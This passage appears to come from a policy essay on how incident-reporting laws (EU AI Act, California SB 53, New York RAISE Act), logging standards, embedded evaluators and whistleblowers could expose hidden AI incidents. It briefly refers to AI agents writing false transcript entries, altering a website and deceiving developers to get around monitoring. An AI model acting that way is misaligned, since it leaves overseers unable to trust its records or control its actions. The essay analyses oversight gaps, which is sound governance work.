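If a deployer discovers the incident and can't reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours, the deployer must report the incident itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* adds that authorities must act within seven days of a notification. This is more useful than the logging rules for catching a provider that doesn't report, because a customer whose files have leaked has its own reasons to tell the authorities.

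artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems now start later, so it is doubtful how much an authority could enforce before December 2027.

The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises a reporting template for these models, under which developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They then have to send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A voluntary code of practice for these models goes further than Article 12, because developers who follow it are expected to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

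A company that breaches the high-risk duties in Articles 12, 19 or 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for giving an authority false or misleading information in reply to a request can be up to 7.5 million euros or 1%. Smaller companies face lower limits.

For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the 3% limit is 300 million euros. At a 2% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be 6 million euros, more than the 2 million dollars the operator saved by staying silent in the earlier example. A fine that size could deter an operator from hiding what happened in a sealed test, if the Act's logging duties covered such tests.

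### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This last duty covers models before release, which the EU's logging duties mostly don't.

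A developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category is more relevant to false logs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false transcript entries in July might meet part of that definition, but it is debatable whether they showed a catastrophic risk.

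SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor or an outside record. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they may disclose that they used none. The law does require the state to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. If an agent altered a website, the site's owner could report this without waiting for the developer, though the state would still have to decide whether the event met the law's definition of an incident.

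The highest fine is 1 million dollars per violation. If a violation has a 2% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most 20,000 dollars, which is trivial for a company with revenue above 500 million dollars. The damage to its reputation would probably matter more. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so publishing a count of unsafe actions could break the law if the count misled readers about such a risk.

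New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers and requires them to publish their safety plans. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer still files the incident report, so the shorter deadline means reports arrive sooner but doesn't make them easier to verify.

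| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine | Does it require a record that the operator doesn't write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, for breaching the logging duties | No, though a separate deployer may have to report |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 1 million dollars | No, though the public can report incidents |
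| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | No |

In all three laws, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident or concludes that one has happened, so a company that never searches its transcripts may never miss a deadline. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to search their records on a fixed schedule and to let an outsider repeat part of the search, as in the Gujarat backchecks. A developer whose searches kept missing incidents would have to explain why.

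### Logging standards

Technical standards could cover some of what the laws leave out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard project on logging by AI systems, and a European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European draft could matter more in law, because if the EU formally recognises a standard under the AI Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

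A standard can still leave difficult choices to the operator. Zhao reviewed drafts on logging, documentation, evaluation and agent authorization, and found that they describe what a system should record or make possible. The drafts available for review did not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A NIST draft on documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole AI systems to future work, so it would not require an operator to document the harness, which usually writes the log.

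Two small additions to a standard would help. It could require the operator to name the writer of each record and anyone who can change it, and require that someone outside the company hold a checkpoint. These requirements wouldn't make an operator log every action, but they would let a regulator easily see when all the records came from one company.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

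In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could solve some of the problems that METR had. A visitor who arrives after an incident has to rely on the records the company kept, but someone who is at the company all year can notice tests missing from the official list of runs, ask for records before anyone deletes them, and learn which staff members understand the logs.

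But working closely with a company can make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became much more honest when the rules changed. An evaluator's independence therefore depends heavily on the terms of the arrangement. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, and whose reports it can edit, would be in a weaker position than the investigators were in July. A fixed term, outside funding, direct access to the records and a right to publish would make an evaluator's position far stronger.

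On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, but without a regulator that can cut off a company's electricity, as Gujarat's could. Companies could fix much of this problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

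### Employees as witnesses

Employees may know things that no log records, such as that a manager recognised an incident and decided not to report it. An incident also gets harder to hide as more people learn of it. If ten employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The real figure could be much lower, because a company will try to let only people it trusts know, and colleagues influence one another.

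SB 53 protects these employees from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

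The protection is narrow. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, so an employee who reports that the company published a count of one instead of seven might not qualify. An engineer who maintains the servers might not qualify either, although in June on-call staff were the first to trace the unusual network traffic to OpenAI's agents. California's general whistleblower law may protect these employees if they report a breach of another law. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

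An employee can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a leaked log is as easy to forge as any other text file. An outside checkpoint helps show whether the leaked log is genuine. Suppose the operator deleted the email from the log of run 212, but an employee had kept a copy of the original four entries. If the copy matched the outsider's earlier checkpoint, the operator could not plausibly claim that the employee had invented the entry. A forged copy would not match, so the checkpoint would also protect the operator from a false accusation.
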